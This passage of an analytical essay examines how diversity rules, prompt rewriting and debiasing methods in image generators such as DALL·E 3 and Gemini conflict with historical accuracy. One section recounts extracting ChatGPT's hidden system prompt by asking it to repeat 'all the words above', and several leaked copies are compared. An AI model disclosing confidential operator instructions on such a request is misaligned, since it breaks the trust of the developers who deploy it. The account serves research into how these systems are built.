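DivBench labels the prompt "Roman legionary" as having a fixed race, and its racial categories are African, East-Asian, Indian and Western. But the Roman Empire included the coast of North Africa. Philomena Mwaura, an academic at Kenyatta University, told the BBC that the region was a mixed society of Berbers, Punic people, freed slaves and settlers from Rome, most of whom regarded themselves as Roman. A Berber legionary doesn't fit neatly into either "African" or "Western". Bellitto adds that the Romans didn't think of race in terms of skin color, so the period's own records can't be used to assign a legionary to one of these categories.

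"Samurai" is also labeled as having a fixed race, and here the label is much more accurate. The known exceptions are a few individuals, such as the English sailor William Adams, and Yasuke, an African man who served the warlord Oda Nobunaga and whose samurai status historians dispute. If a user asks for "a samurai", the image should show a Japanese man or woman.

"Olympic medal winner" is also in the fixed-race column, which looks like a plain mistake because athletes of every race have won Olympic medals. The printed list doesn't give the race assigned to each item, so a reader can't tell what the team had in mind. If the scoring follows that label, a model that draws a realistic range of medalists loses points for accuracy.

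The paper opens with Gemini's racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers as an example of over-diversification, but its printed list fixes only gender for "Wehrmacht soldier". Images of Black men in Wehrmacht uniform would therefore not violate the label. This is probably because the format allows each item at most one fixed attribute. "Tsar" has the reverse problem, with a fixed race but no fixed gender. "Sumo wrestler" has no fixed attribute, although professional sumo admits only men.

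The paper presents its definitions as only one categorization "among many valid alternatives". That disclaimer is fair for the legionary but doesn't cover the medalist. Each group has 20 items, so one doubtful label affects 5% of its group, which matters when the benchmark's scores are used to rank models.

### Strict labels or ranges

The main argument for strict labels is that they prevent pictures like Gemini's soldiers, which Jacobi and Sag describe in *We are the AI Problem* (2024) as depicting "minorities as their own historical oppressors". A developer who labels German soldiers as white will be wrong about a small number of men, but will never produce that kind of picture unless a user asks for one. Strict labels are also easy to apply and check, since two people can agree that a picture of a female pope is an error without first agreeing on a percentage.

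These arguments are strongest where the picture involves persecution. A Black samurai in response to a plain prompt is odd, but few people would find it offensive. If a developer labels the soldier more strictly than the samurai, the labels reflect both how rare the exception was and how much harm a mistake does. That seems defensible, but the developer should judge the two separately, because historical records can inform only the judgment of rarity.

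Ranges are more accurate than strict labels for most periods and places. Under a strict label, an accurate picture of an Indian Legion soldier would count as an error, and women would be either required or forbidden in a picture of a crowd that included some. But a range needs numbers, and for most of history nobody has them. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić offer their own estimates as one possible measure and state that they are not "an expected standard". One compromise is to record which groups took part but not how many people each supplied. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, which lists all the groups involved in each historical event and identifies the dominant one.

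Strict labels are appropriate when a definition, binding rule or complete list fixes the attribute. When the prompt gives a period and place, a developer without reliable numbers can still separate what was usual, what was rare but documented, and what did not occur. These three categories are enough to prevent Gemini's worst pictures without inventing percentages for a setting such as 14th-century Burgundy.

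### When the user wants something that never happened

All of this applies only when the user hasn't specified who to show. Someone who types "a Black woman as pope" has, so Church law doesn't matter. Hutchinson and colleagues note that a description can be of an imagined world, and that entertainment may carry no expectation of truthfulness. People have long told stories that depart from the historical record. The medieval legend of Pope Joan is about a woman who became pope, and the musical *Hamilton* cast Black and Latino actors as the American founders. A generator that "corrected" a request for either would repeat Firefly's mistake of overriding an attribute the user had specified, as it did when it replaced an old white man in a comic.

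Explicit words in the prompt should therefore outrank every other way of determining a person's attributes. The same picture of a Black founder can be right if the user asked for that change and wrong if the system chose it.

Invented settings loosen the constraints further. "A knight in a kingdom of dragons" borrows the look of medieval Europe but isn't set there, so European history doesn't determine the knight's race. Prompts such as "a cartoon Viking" are harder because they don't indicate whether the setting is historical or invented. The drawing style is weak evidence of fiction, since children's history books also use cartoons.

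A photorealistic image of a Black Wehrmacht officer could also mislead people who never saw the prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that viewers may believe a false photorealistic image more readily than a false text. Refusing all requests for such images would block novelists and filmmakers, whom a visible caption would hinder much less. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that users are more receptive to diversity when its context is transparent and authentic, which gives some support to labeling recast scenes.

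## How does a prompt-rewriting rule override what the prompt already settles?

ChatGPT is the best-documented example, because users could get it to print its system prompt, the instructions OpenAI had written for it to receive before the user types anything. In December 2023 the ethicist Derek Leben asked ChatGPT to repeat all the words above his message, and it printed a list that included rules for using DALL·E 3. Conitzer and Leben discuss these rules in *How ChatGPT Has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (2024).

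Rule 8, the diversity rule, required ChatGPT to give a descent and a gender for each person in a picture. ChatGPT had to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability", and OpenAI listed six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Under the same rule, ChatGPT's choices "should be grounded in reality".

The rule is very likely genuine, although a chatbot can make up text and OpenAI had not officially confirmed these rules when The Decoder published an earlier version in *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. The Decoder got the same text from different accounts. In *Now add a walrus*, the programmer Willison (2023) extracted his own copy and wrote that he had yet to see a documented case of a leaked system prompt that turned out to be wrong. The equal-probability line also appears in a copy from November 7, 2023,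 on the web page *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, and in one that a GitHub user posted on December 6 (sinsunsan (2023), in *You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI*).

### From the user's words to the picture

A developer building a journaling app posted a complete example on OpenAI's forum under the title *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*. His prompt described a scene from his childhood on a farm in the early 1990s. A boy of about ten stands by an irrigation engine. Water bursts through the road and soaks a man named Leroy Cook in his pickup truck, while the boy's parents and younger brother look on. The prompt didn't mention anyone's race.

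OpenAI's system rewrote this text before drawing anything. In the new version the boy was Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father Black and his younger brother white. The system also replaced Leroy Cook's name with "a Middle-Eastern man" but kept most of the other details.

The image model then worked from the new version alone. Willison inspected the data that ChatGPT sent to DALL·E 3 in one of his own conversations, and found only the rewritten prompt, the image size and a seed, which is a number that sets the random starting noise. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write down a similar pipeline in symbols. Adapted to ChatGPT, with $y$ for the user's prompt, $s$ for the system prompt, $y'$ for the rewritten prompt and $\epsilon$ for the random noise, it is

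$$y' = f(y; s), \qquad x = g(y', \epsilon).$$

The picture $x$ depends on the user's words only through the rewritten prompt $y'$, so anything the language model drops is lost, and anything it adds counts as much as what the user wrote.

The leaked rules are ChatGPT's, but the developer had used OpenAI's programming interface (API). The rewritten prompt still used five of the six descents on ChatGPT's list, so the API probably had a similar rule.

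The developer admitted that his prompt hadn't specified white people or even a country, so the rewritten scene isn't false the way a female pope is. But the prompt did settle something about race, because it described a family, and close relatives usually look alike. Adoption or remarriage could produce the family in the rewritten prompt, but that is an unlikely guess when the user had said nothing unusual about the family.

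### Why the image model follows the added word

An image model learns from pictures with captions. Captions that contain "Black man" mostly belong to pictures of Black men, so those words are strong evidence of what the person should look like. "German soldier" and "1943" are only indirect evidence of his race. In the earlier notation, they affect race through $P(a \mid y)$, the mix the model produces when the prompt doesn't name an attribute. Once the rewritten prompt contains the word "Black", nearly all the probability moves to that value. The context still determines the uniform, the helmet and the ruined street, but it barely affects the man's race. This would produce the kind of picture Gemini's users got, with a roughly correct uniform on a person who doesn't fit the setting.

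The image model can't distinguish "Black" written by the user from "Black" inserted by the language model, so it isn't malfunctioning when it follows the inserted word. OpenAI designed DALL·E 3 to follow captions more faithfully than DALL·E 2 did, which presumably made it follow inserted words more faithfully too.

One added word can also change more than the person it describes. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park that differed only in that one called him Japanese. The word changed both the man's ethnicity and the blurred background. In another test, describing a guitarist as Asian made the violinist beside him look Asian too, though the prompt didn't specify her race. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt".

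Image models don't always follow the rewritten prompt. The developer with the farm scene thought DALL·E did a poor job of showing all the diversity in it. Park and colleagues gave occupation-only prompts to generators in which a language model processes the prompt. They decoded the language model's internal representation back into words and found that the demographic attributes in those words matched the pictures in 64% of cases. That figure covers cues the language model had picked up by itself, and an explicit word in the prompt probably has a stronger effect.

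Rewriting can also remove the words that settled an attribute. Rule 9 in sinsunsan's copy told ChatGPT to disguise real people and avoid revealing titles, so "Pope" or "Dalai Lama" became "religious figure". ChatGPT had to preserve the person's gender and physique, but the rule didn't mention race. In one of OpenAI's own examples, "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", with nothing to indicate that the leader is Korean. In another, Nelson Mandela became an "elderly black politician", so the language model sometimes kept race. It isn't clear whether the rule covered "a pope" without a name. If it did, the image model would have received a prompt for a religious figure, with little to indicate what that person should look like.

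### What literal compliance would produce

Suppose that ChatGPT had followed the equal-probability line to the letter and drawn one of the six listed descents at random for each person. Two of them, Caucasian and White, fit a typical German soldier of 1943. The chance that four soldiers all fit is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{6}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{81} \approx 1.2\%.$$

OpenAI did not set a ratio for gender. If ChatGPT chose men and women equally often, the chance that four popes would all be men would be $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, or about 6%. The soldiers should also be men, and the chance that all four would be both white and male would be $(1/6)^4$, or less than 0.1%.

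These numbers depend on OpenAI's list of six descents, which counts white people twice. "Caucasian" and "White" mean the same thing in ordinary American usage, so following the list literally would make a third of all people white and a sixth Black, which is not equal probability. The list also omits East Asians. OpenAI called the six descents "some examples", so ChatGPT could have added others. If it added two that don't fit a German soldier, the 1.2% would fall to 0.4%.

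Language models don't roll dice, though, and the rewritten prompts that users posted look too even for random draws. In another forum thread, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a developer had asked for a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. In the rewritten prompt Kate was Caucasian, and her four friends were Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle-Eastern. The farm scene also had five people, and they too came from those five groups, one from each. If the system drew from the six labels at random, five people would turn out this way only

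$$\frac{2 \cdot 5!}{6^5} = \frac{240}{7776} \approx 3.1\%$$

of the time, and it would happen in both scenes about once in a thousand tries. People tend to post the most striking cases, so this proves little. Still, it looks as if the language model treated equal probability as an instruction to include one of each. A picture of four German soldiers made that way would contain at most one white man.

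All of this describes what the rule implied, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT drew such soldiers.

### A test that reads words

Developers did not mean such rules to apply to every prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 rule covered prompts that did not specify race or gender, and the company wrote that ChatGPT would transform a prompt for DALL·E 3 only if it was "ungrounded". So the rule has a condition. Let $T(y) = 1$ if prompt $y$ contains a word for the attribute in question, such as "Black" or "woman", and $T(y) = 0$ if it doesn't. A rule that relies on this test produces the mix

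$$P_{\text{rule}}(a \mid y) = \begin{cases} P(a \mid y) & \text{if } T(y) = 1,\\ q(a) & \text{if } T(y) = 0. \end{cases}$$

The prompt "a pope" contains no word for gender, so the test treats it as underspecified, and the fixed mix $q(a)$ replaces the mix the model learned.

The replacement does what the developer wants when the prompt asks for a firefighter, but it overrides a correct result when the prompt asks for a pope. The image model has seen many pictures of popes, and they show men, so it would have drawn a man without the rule. It learned to draw male CEOs in the same way. The association with men is a stereotype for CEOs and a fact for popes, but a test that looks only for demographic words can't distinguish the two cases because neither "CEO" nor "pope" contains such a word.

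The earlier set $S(y)$ contains the values that can appear in a correct picture. If the image model obeys the rewritten prompt, the share of people drawn with an impossible value is

$$\sum_{a \notin S(y)} q(a).$$

This is zero for the firefighter, one half for the gender of a pope and, leaving aside rare exceptions, two thirds for the soldier's descent. The formula doesn't include the quality of the image model, so a developer can't fix the problem by training a better model.

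AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) published a rule of this type, including its exact test, in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They placed GPT-4 between the user and the image model Stable Diffusion XL to check whether the prompt included "any country, nationality, or race or ethnicity", and whether the subject's gender was female, male or unknown. The system then inserted a random race or gender wherever the user hadn't specified one. This greatly reduced the skew for the professions they tested.

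Those questions would give mixed results on historical prompts. "A German soldier in 1943" includes a nationality, so the system would leave the soldier's race alone. "A pope" doesn't, so the pope would get a random race. The gender question is better designed because it asks for the subject's gender even if the prompt doesn't state it, so GPT-4 could answer "male" for a pope from general knowledge. The race question can also prevent a reasonable change. "An American doctor" would get no added race because it includes a nationality, although American doctors come from every racial group. AlDahoul and colleagues used nationality as a stand-in for race, which works poorly for any country with a mixed population.

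### Instructions that pull against each other

The phrase "grounded in reality" could in principle have prevented inaccurate images of popes and soldiers, but OpenAI illustrated it with the instruction that people in a given occupation "should not be the same gender or race", which is realistic for doctors but not for popes. OpenAI also encouraged choices that "may be insightful or unique sometimes", wording that does little to discourage rare exceptions.

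sinsunsan's copy includes a line that Conitzer and Leben left out. It told ChatGPT not to alter memes or "fictional character origins" and to maintain the intent of the original prompt. There was no such exemption for history. Read literally, the rule protected the origins of Sherlock Holmes but not those of a medieval king, unless ChatGPT inferred from the prompt's "intent" that the king should look like one.

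A language model that receives both "EQUAL probability" and "grounded in reality" can't satisfy both when the prompt asks for German soldiers, and OpenAI didn't say which took priority. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts by giving five small and medium-sized language models a system prompt with two opposing roles of equal standing, such as a buyer and a seller, and then setting them ordinary tasks. The models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of responses, compromised in 30%, kept the two roles separate in 23% and refused in 2%. Half of the responses never mentioned a conflict, although the models raised it 96% of the time when the researchers asked whether the roles were compatible.

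He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, found that models also often fail to point out contradictions within a user's own request, such as asking for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. The best model they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, alerted the user in only 45%.

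Neither experiment involved pictures or the version of GPT-4 that ran ChatGPT in 2023. But ChatGPT had even less opportunity to raise a conflict, because OpenAI had told it not to ask permission before generating an image and not to mention the image descriptions before or after. Users could find the rewritten prompt only by clicking on the picture, as Willison did.

The equal-probability instruction probably had more influence. It is specific, it includes a list to choose from, and OpenAI put "EQUAL" in capitals twice. To follow "grounded in reality", the model would have had to use facts about who served in the German army and give them priority over that instruction. But small changes in wording could have changed the result. Lee and colleagues found that changing how they combined the two roles shifted the pattern of responses almost nine times as much as simple paraphrasing did. A developer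 therefore can't predict what such a rule will do just by reading it, and has to test it on prompts about popes and soldiers.

### Four possible targets

Even a perfectly consistent diversity rule needs a target demographic mix. Conitzer and Leben set out four options, using Black doctors in the United States as their example. The US census has five official racial groups, and Black Americans make up about 14% of the population but only 6% of doctors. The last column below applies the same options to popes.

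| Target | Black people among doctors | Women among popes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every group | 20% | 50% |
| Each group's share of the population | 14% | About 50% |
| Each group's share of the people who hold the role | 6% | 0% |
| No intervention | Unclear, perhaps under 6% | Probably close to 0% |

Conitzer and Leben identify equal probability as the target OpenAI used in ChatGPT. They object that it can give 20% of generated people a trait that only 1% of the population has. OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2 was closer to the population target because it based its weights on the world's population. Conitzer and Leben think the best candidates are the population target, which represents the world as it ideally ought to be, and the role-holder target, which represents the world as it is. They add that one could argue for going further towards equal probability to compensate for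 past unfairness.

That disagreement makes sense for doctors but not for popes, because drawing a past pope as a woman hides the exclusion of women from the papacy rather than compensating for it. For historical prompts, the role-holder target is the right one, and it matches the target distribution $t(a \mid y)$ defined earlier. But if developers applied it to every prompt, it would preserve inequalities that many of them want their pictures to counteract. For example, only about 8% of the firefighters would be women. A developer who prefers the population target for doctors therefore needs a second target for popes and a way to tell which prompts call for it, and Rule 8 included neither.

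*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose the target demographic mix. Someone who types "a doctor" can ask for US or worldwide proportions, and a language model looks up the figures and writes a separate prompt for each group in those proportions. For a prompt without known statistics, such as "a happy person", the model must return no demographic data and a confidence score of zero. Letting users choose avoids imposing one mix on everyone, but a user who wants a picture of a pope shouldn't have to choose a population first.

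### After the rule

Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed Rule 8 about a month after Leben extracted it, and the copy of ChatGPT's instructions from February 20, 2024, doesn't contain it. Conitzer and Leben don't know why OpenAI removed it. The complaints about Gemini probably weren't the reason, since they came in February and Conitzer had noticed the change in January.

Removing the rule from ChatGPT's instructions did not stop OpenAI's systems from adding demographic words. The developer with the farm scene compared his result to posts he had seen about Gemini, so he must have been writing after the rule disappeared from ChatGPT. In March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor got rewritten prompts containing "a diverse group", though Rule 8 had forbidden the word "diverse". OpenAI may have replaced the rule, or the language model may have added the word without being instructed to. *Text-to-Image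 Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) also found "diverse", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic" in rewritten prompts when the words were not in the originals.

The same study shows that rewriting can distort a picture without changing anyone's race. The researchers requested pictures of people of various nationalities doing everyday activities, and labeled some of the depictions impractical. The word "traditional" appeared in 23.2% of the rewritten prompts behind those pictures, compared with 4.7% of the others.

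A developer who drops a diversity rule gets the image model's defaults back, which aren't always accurate. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of a soldier with Stable Diffusion XL and no diversity rule. Their software classified 57% of the soldiers as Black, 31% as white and almost none as women. The prompt didn't mention Germany or 1943, and adding them would presumably have changed the mix. Still, a model's defaults for a historical subject need testing as much as a rule does.

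The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *ChatGPT image bias* that OpenAI's API still rewrote image prompts in November 2026 and returned the new text to the developer. Developers can therefore check for added ethnicities, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI still adds them. Popular AI also cites a Microsoft study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%, so rewriting can hinder users who know exactly what they want, regardless of how it affects the race and gender of the people shown.

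Rule 8 belonged to ChatGPT, and Google has never published an equivalent for Gemini. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Peter Gostev, an AI expert, shared a way to get Gemini to show the prompts it submitted when generating images. He observed that Google's rewritten prompts mentioned different ethnicities. This is better evidence of rewriting than the caption on Robertson's senators, but it doesn't establish what proportions Google aimed for or which prompts triggered the additions. The 1.2% figure therefore applies to OpenAI's wording and isn't an estimate of how often Gemini drew German soldiers correctly.

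## Why do methods that act inside the image model make the same mistake?

Offert and Phan complained that OpenAI's 2022 rule corrected the user instead of the model. Researchers have since built many methods that leave the user's words alone and change what the image model does with them. These methods adjust the embedding of the prompt, the process that forms the picture, or the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Most of them push every prompt towards the same mix of people, whether it asks for a pope or a CEO. Their published tests consist mostly of job titles.

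### Steering the picture as it forms

At each step of diffusion, the model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture. To make the result fit the prompt, it computes that estimate with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, added one more term:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t, y) - \epsilon(x_t)\bigr] + \gamma(x_t, e).$$

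Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $\epsilon(x_t)$ the noise estimate without a prompt, $\epsilon(x_t, y)$ the estimate with prompt $y$, and $s$ the weight of the prompt. The new term $\gamma$ pushes the picture towards one description in $e$ and away from the other, for example towards "female person" and away from "male person". A random draw decides the direction for each picture. The prompt affects $\gamma$ only through the unfinished picture, and it doesn't affect the draw.

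The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), reports a test on about 150 occupations with 250 pictures each. The direction was equally likely to be male or female, whatever the model would have drawn unaided. The median share of women was within four percentage points of 50%, both for jobs mostly done by women in the training pictures and for jobs mostly done by men. The word "dishwasher" caused trouble because it is also a kitchen appliance.

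The guidance left the rest of each picture largely intact, including the features that identify the job. This is useful when the prompt is "a firefighter", but for "a German soldier in 1943", the guidance would keep the uniform and change the man wearing it.

Friedrich and colleagues' design allows some selectivity through a lookup table of concepts that need correcting, so a developer could include "firefighter" and leave out "pope". But a table that only matches words would also apply to "a firefighter in Tokyo in 1850". Their experiments applied guidance to every prompt, so they didn't test whether the table could distinguish such prompts from those that need correcting.

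*Beyond Overcorrection* tests a simpler version of Fair Diffusion that has no table. It adds "male" or "female" guidance with equal probability to every prompt, and does the same for race. If the guidance always worked, half of all popes would be women, as with a rewriting rule. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a smaller share of the attributes it drew were correct than when a language model first decided which attributes to vary.

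Guidance doesn't always work, though. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that Fair Diffusion reduced a gender-bias score by 34.5% on simple prompts. On longer prompts that described a scene, the reduction was only 2.7% with Stable Diffusion 2, but about 38% with the newer Stable Diffusion XL. These percentages are rough, because some of the reported scores exceed the maximum that the printed formula allows. Still, guidance may fail to change the images from a detailed prompt about a pope for the same reason that it fails to correct the gender skew in images from a detailed prompt about an engineer. If a developer strengthens the guidance to correct that skew, the model will also produce more female popes.

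### A memory that counts popes

Kang and colleagues' own method, FairGen, replaces the random draw with a record of past images. It groups similar prompts and tracks how often each group has produced, say, men and women. If the pictures for "computer programmer" have mostly shown men, FairGen steers the next one towards a woman. To work out how to steer it, FairGen has a language model write two versions of the user's prompt, one with a woman and one with a man, and uses the difference between the resulting noise estimates.

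FairGen therefore steers every image and uses the prompt only to determine how. The number that sets the direction is always $+1$ or $-1$, never $0$, so no setting leaves an attribute alone. With a target of one half and perfect guidance, random steering would still produce four male popes in a row one time in sixteen. FairGen would count the first male pope as an imbalance and produce two men and two women every time.

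Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts from ten domains, including healthcare, politics and sports but not history. They had a language model suggest topics for each domain, such as diseases for healthcare. Their main comparison applies a target of one half to every prompt, so if the list of diseases included prostate cancer, an accurate set of patients would count as biased.

More recent steering methods address other problems. Ordinary steering pushes everyone in a group picture the same way, which makes them look alike. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham, 2026) locates each person in the unfinished picture and pushes each one separately. That helps with "a team of engineers", but it could also put several ethnicities into a single picture of German soldiers. *Debias Anything* (2026) uses pairs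 of text prompts to define the steering directions and steers a whole batch of images towards set proportions. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) steers away from the regions that the model associates with a biased concept.

### Removing gender from the embedding

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, change the prompt's embedding before the image model uses it. They start with a small set of prompts labeled by group, such as "a lady playing computer" and "an Asian man holding a phone". From their embeddings they compute $\Sigma_X$, which describes how the embeddings vary, and $B$, which has one row per group with that group's average direction. They then look for a matrix $P$ whose columns are the directions to keep:

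$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\; -\operatorname{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma_X P) + \lambda \lVert BP \rVert_F^2.$$

The trace term is the variance that remains along the kept directions. Because it has a minus sign, minimizing the expression preserves as much of that variance, and so of the prompts' meaning, as possible. The other term measures how much of the group directions remains, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize it. The method then replaces a new prompt's embedding $v$ with $PP^\top v$.

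In the simplest case, a single direction $g$ of length one separates men from women, and $P$ drops it and keeps everything else. The new embedding is

$$v' = v - (g^\top v)\,g.$$

The number $g^\top v$ measures how male or female the prompt is. A tilt towards men is a stereotype for "a CEO" but a fact for "a pope". The subtraction removes both tilts, because their source can't be recovered from the number. The objective can't separate the two cases either, because it contains only the labeled prompts, and Fu and colleagues fix $P$ before any user enters a prompt.

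Removing the group directions tends to produce neutral-looking people, such as a firefighter who is always clean-shaven. FairImagen therefore adds a random nudge back along those directions. The nudge seems to produce most of the effect, so FairImagen also works largely by random steering. In one comparison, the gender score was 0.136 without the projection, 0.167 with the projection and undirected noise, and 0.455 with the projection and nudges along the group directions.

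The method in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) adjusts the embedding repeatedly while the picture forms. The paper presents results for prompts that name a profession.

### The pope, the King of France and a blacksmith

Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen on prompts that imply a gender, citing press reports on Gemini's pictures as a reason. The prompts were "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". FairImagen kept drawing mostly men. FairPrompt, a comparison method that divides explicit words for each group evenly among the pictures, lost the historical gender, though it drew only slightly more women. Fu and colleagues report that "most" of the other methods still drew predominantly men, but they don't name these methods or give percentages.

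Fu and colleagues conclude that FairImagen adapts to the intent of the prompt. Nothing in the method could do that, because it applies the same projection and the same kind of nudge to every prompt. A simpler explanation is that a weak push lost to a strong association. The main experiments fit this explanation. With two genders, Fu and colleagues' fairness score equals twice the share of the less common one, so their results for 100 professions translate into these average shares:

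| Method | Fairness score | Share of the less common gender |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, unmodified | 0.167 | 8% |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 28% |
| FairPrompt | 0.732 | 37% |

FairPrompt had a stronger effect on the professions, and it is the method that added women to the images for historical prompts. Half of its popes should have been women, but the increase was only slight, so the added word often had no effect on the image.

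If this explanation is right, FairImagen protects strong associations whether or not they are true. If the model nearly always draws men in a particular job, that pattern would resist correction, as it does for the papacy. If the subject determines an attribute but the model only weakly associates the two, the attribute would not be protected. Race in pictures of soldiers could be such a case, since AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL drew most soldiers as Black without any diversity rule. Fu and colleagues tested only gender, so their results don't cover this case.

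"Mostly men" is also too weak a standard for popes, because a single woman among them is an error. It may be about right for medieval blacksmiths, since that trade and period imply a mix of men and women. Fu and colleagues are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they warn that removing bias may distort prompts with strong ties to a culture or a historical period.

### Retraining the model

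A developer can also change the image model's weights. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) train the model further with a loss that measures how far its pictures are from a target mix the developer chooses. The target need not be equal. In one experiment, the age target was 75% young and 25% old, while gender and race were balanced.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs with the desired properties. Their method, Fair-GRPO, works as follows:

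1. The model draws $N = 20$ pictures for one prompt.
2. Software classifies the gender, age and race of the person in each picture.
3. Each picture earns a reward that depends on how common its categories are in the batch.
4. Training makes the rewarded kinds of pictures more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

For a category with $N_k$ of the $N$ pictures, the basic reward is

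$$r_k = \log\frac{N - N_k + \epsilon}{N_k + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that a batch for "a pope" contained 19 men and one woman. Each man would earn about $\log(1/19) \approx -2.9$, and the woman would earn $+2.9$. The model would lose reward for every accurate picture until half of its popes were women.

Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 neutral portrait prompts, none of them about popes, so the effect on popes depends on how the training carries over to new wording. It carried over unevenly to the adjectives they tested. On a gender-diversity scale from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 0.05 to 0.45 for "aggressive" people, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for "professional" ones and from 0.40 to 0.31 for "successful" ones. The overall fairness score still rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Because the results on open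 prompts were this mixed, we can't predict what the retrained model would do with a prompt for a pope.

To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues compared pictures made before and after training. The pictures showed five everyday scenes and objects, including a café, a subway and vegetables. They held up well, but prompts like these can't show whether the trained model depicts historical figures such as popes inaccurately.

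*Beyond Overcorrection* states that fine-tuning methods over-diversify too. That is plausible, but its own experiments cover only steering and prompt rewriting.

### Which methods faced a fixed prompt?

| Method | Tests on prompts that fix an attribute |
|---|---|
| FairGen (Kang and colleagues) | None in the main experiments |
| Kupssinskü and colleagues | None in the abstract, which lists nurse, firefighter and CEO |
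| FairImagen (Fu and colleagues) | Three prompts, gender only |
| Fair-GRPO (Chen and colleagues) | None |
| Kim and colleagues | None in the abstract |
| *Debias Anything* | None in the abstract |
| Thirugnana Sambandham | None in the abstract, which reports on occupations with a skew |

### Why an equal-proportion score can't register the error

Adding popes to these tests would not be enough, because the usual scores would be higher for the wrong pictures. Fu and colleagues' score is 0 when all the popes are men and 1 when half are women. Chen and colleagues use entropy, which measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the categories and gives the same two values. With a target of one half, Kang and colleagues' score also rates the all-male set as biased as possible.

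No better formula of this kind can solve the problem. Each score depends only on the mix of people in the pictures, and an all-male set of CEOs has the same mix as an all-male set of popes. Any score computed from the mix alone must rate the two sets equally. To separate them, it also has to include the target distribution $t(a \mid y)$ for the prompt, for example as

$$D(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\hat p(a \mid y) - t(a \mid y)\bigr|,$$

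where $\hat p(a \mid y)$ is the mix in the generated pictures. With an all-male target, an all-male set of popes is at distance 0 and a half-female set at distance 0.5. If the target for CEOs is equal shares, the two values swap.

Some details of the existing scores would make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues chose entropy because it heavily penalizes a model when a group is missing from its pictures, but popes should all be drawn as men. They also multiply the values for gender, age and race, so a zero on any one makes the combined score zero, and they give extra weight to the prompts with the lowest scores. A few popes and kings among the test prompts would therefore sharply lower the rating of a model that drew them correctly.

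Fu and colleagues tuned each method in their comparison to maximize the average of fairness, accuracy and image quality. If a method made half of its popes women, its fairness on that prompt would rise from 0 to 1. Accuracy and quality would have to fall by a combined 1 point to cancel that gain, and they barely changed on the professions.

Accuracy in this average is how closely the picture matches the prompt, as measured by CLIP, the pair of encoders described earlier. A picture of a woman in papal robes might score slightly lower because CLIP associates popes with men. But Friedrich and colleagues found that CLIP also places pictures of men closer to careers and engineering than it places pictures of women. A picture of a female CEO would therefore probably score lower as well, so the score can't be used to tell which of the two pictures is wrong.

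These researchers could fairly reply that they designed their scores for open prompts, where equal shares are a defensible goal. But if so, we can't tell from a good score whether it is safe to apply the method to every prompt a user types.

The mathematics of these methods doesn't require equal shares either. Fair Diffusion can use a 70/30 split, and FairGen accepts any target proportion. Chen and colleagues give a version of their reward for a desired share $p_k$:

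$$r_k = \log\frac{N p_k + \epsilon}{N_k + \epsilon}.$$

With $p_k = 1$ for men and 0 for women, the 19 male popes would each receive a reward slightly above zero, and the one woman would receive a large penalty. The same training would then keep the popes male, provided someone had supplied the right target for that prompt. Kang and colleagues explicitly leave the choice of a fair target outside the scope of their work.

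## How much historical accuracy do diversity rules cost, and is the cost unavoidable?

In 2024, Wan and colleagues found that adding a request for diversity to prompts about real historical events lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy about race by roughly eight percentage points, from an already low level. They used DoFaiR, a benchmark for demographic factuality, meaning how well the race and gender mix in an image matches that of the real people in the event depicted. They call the loss a "factuality tax", and it is unavoidable only under rules that treat every prompt alike.

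### Where the right answers come from

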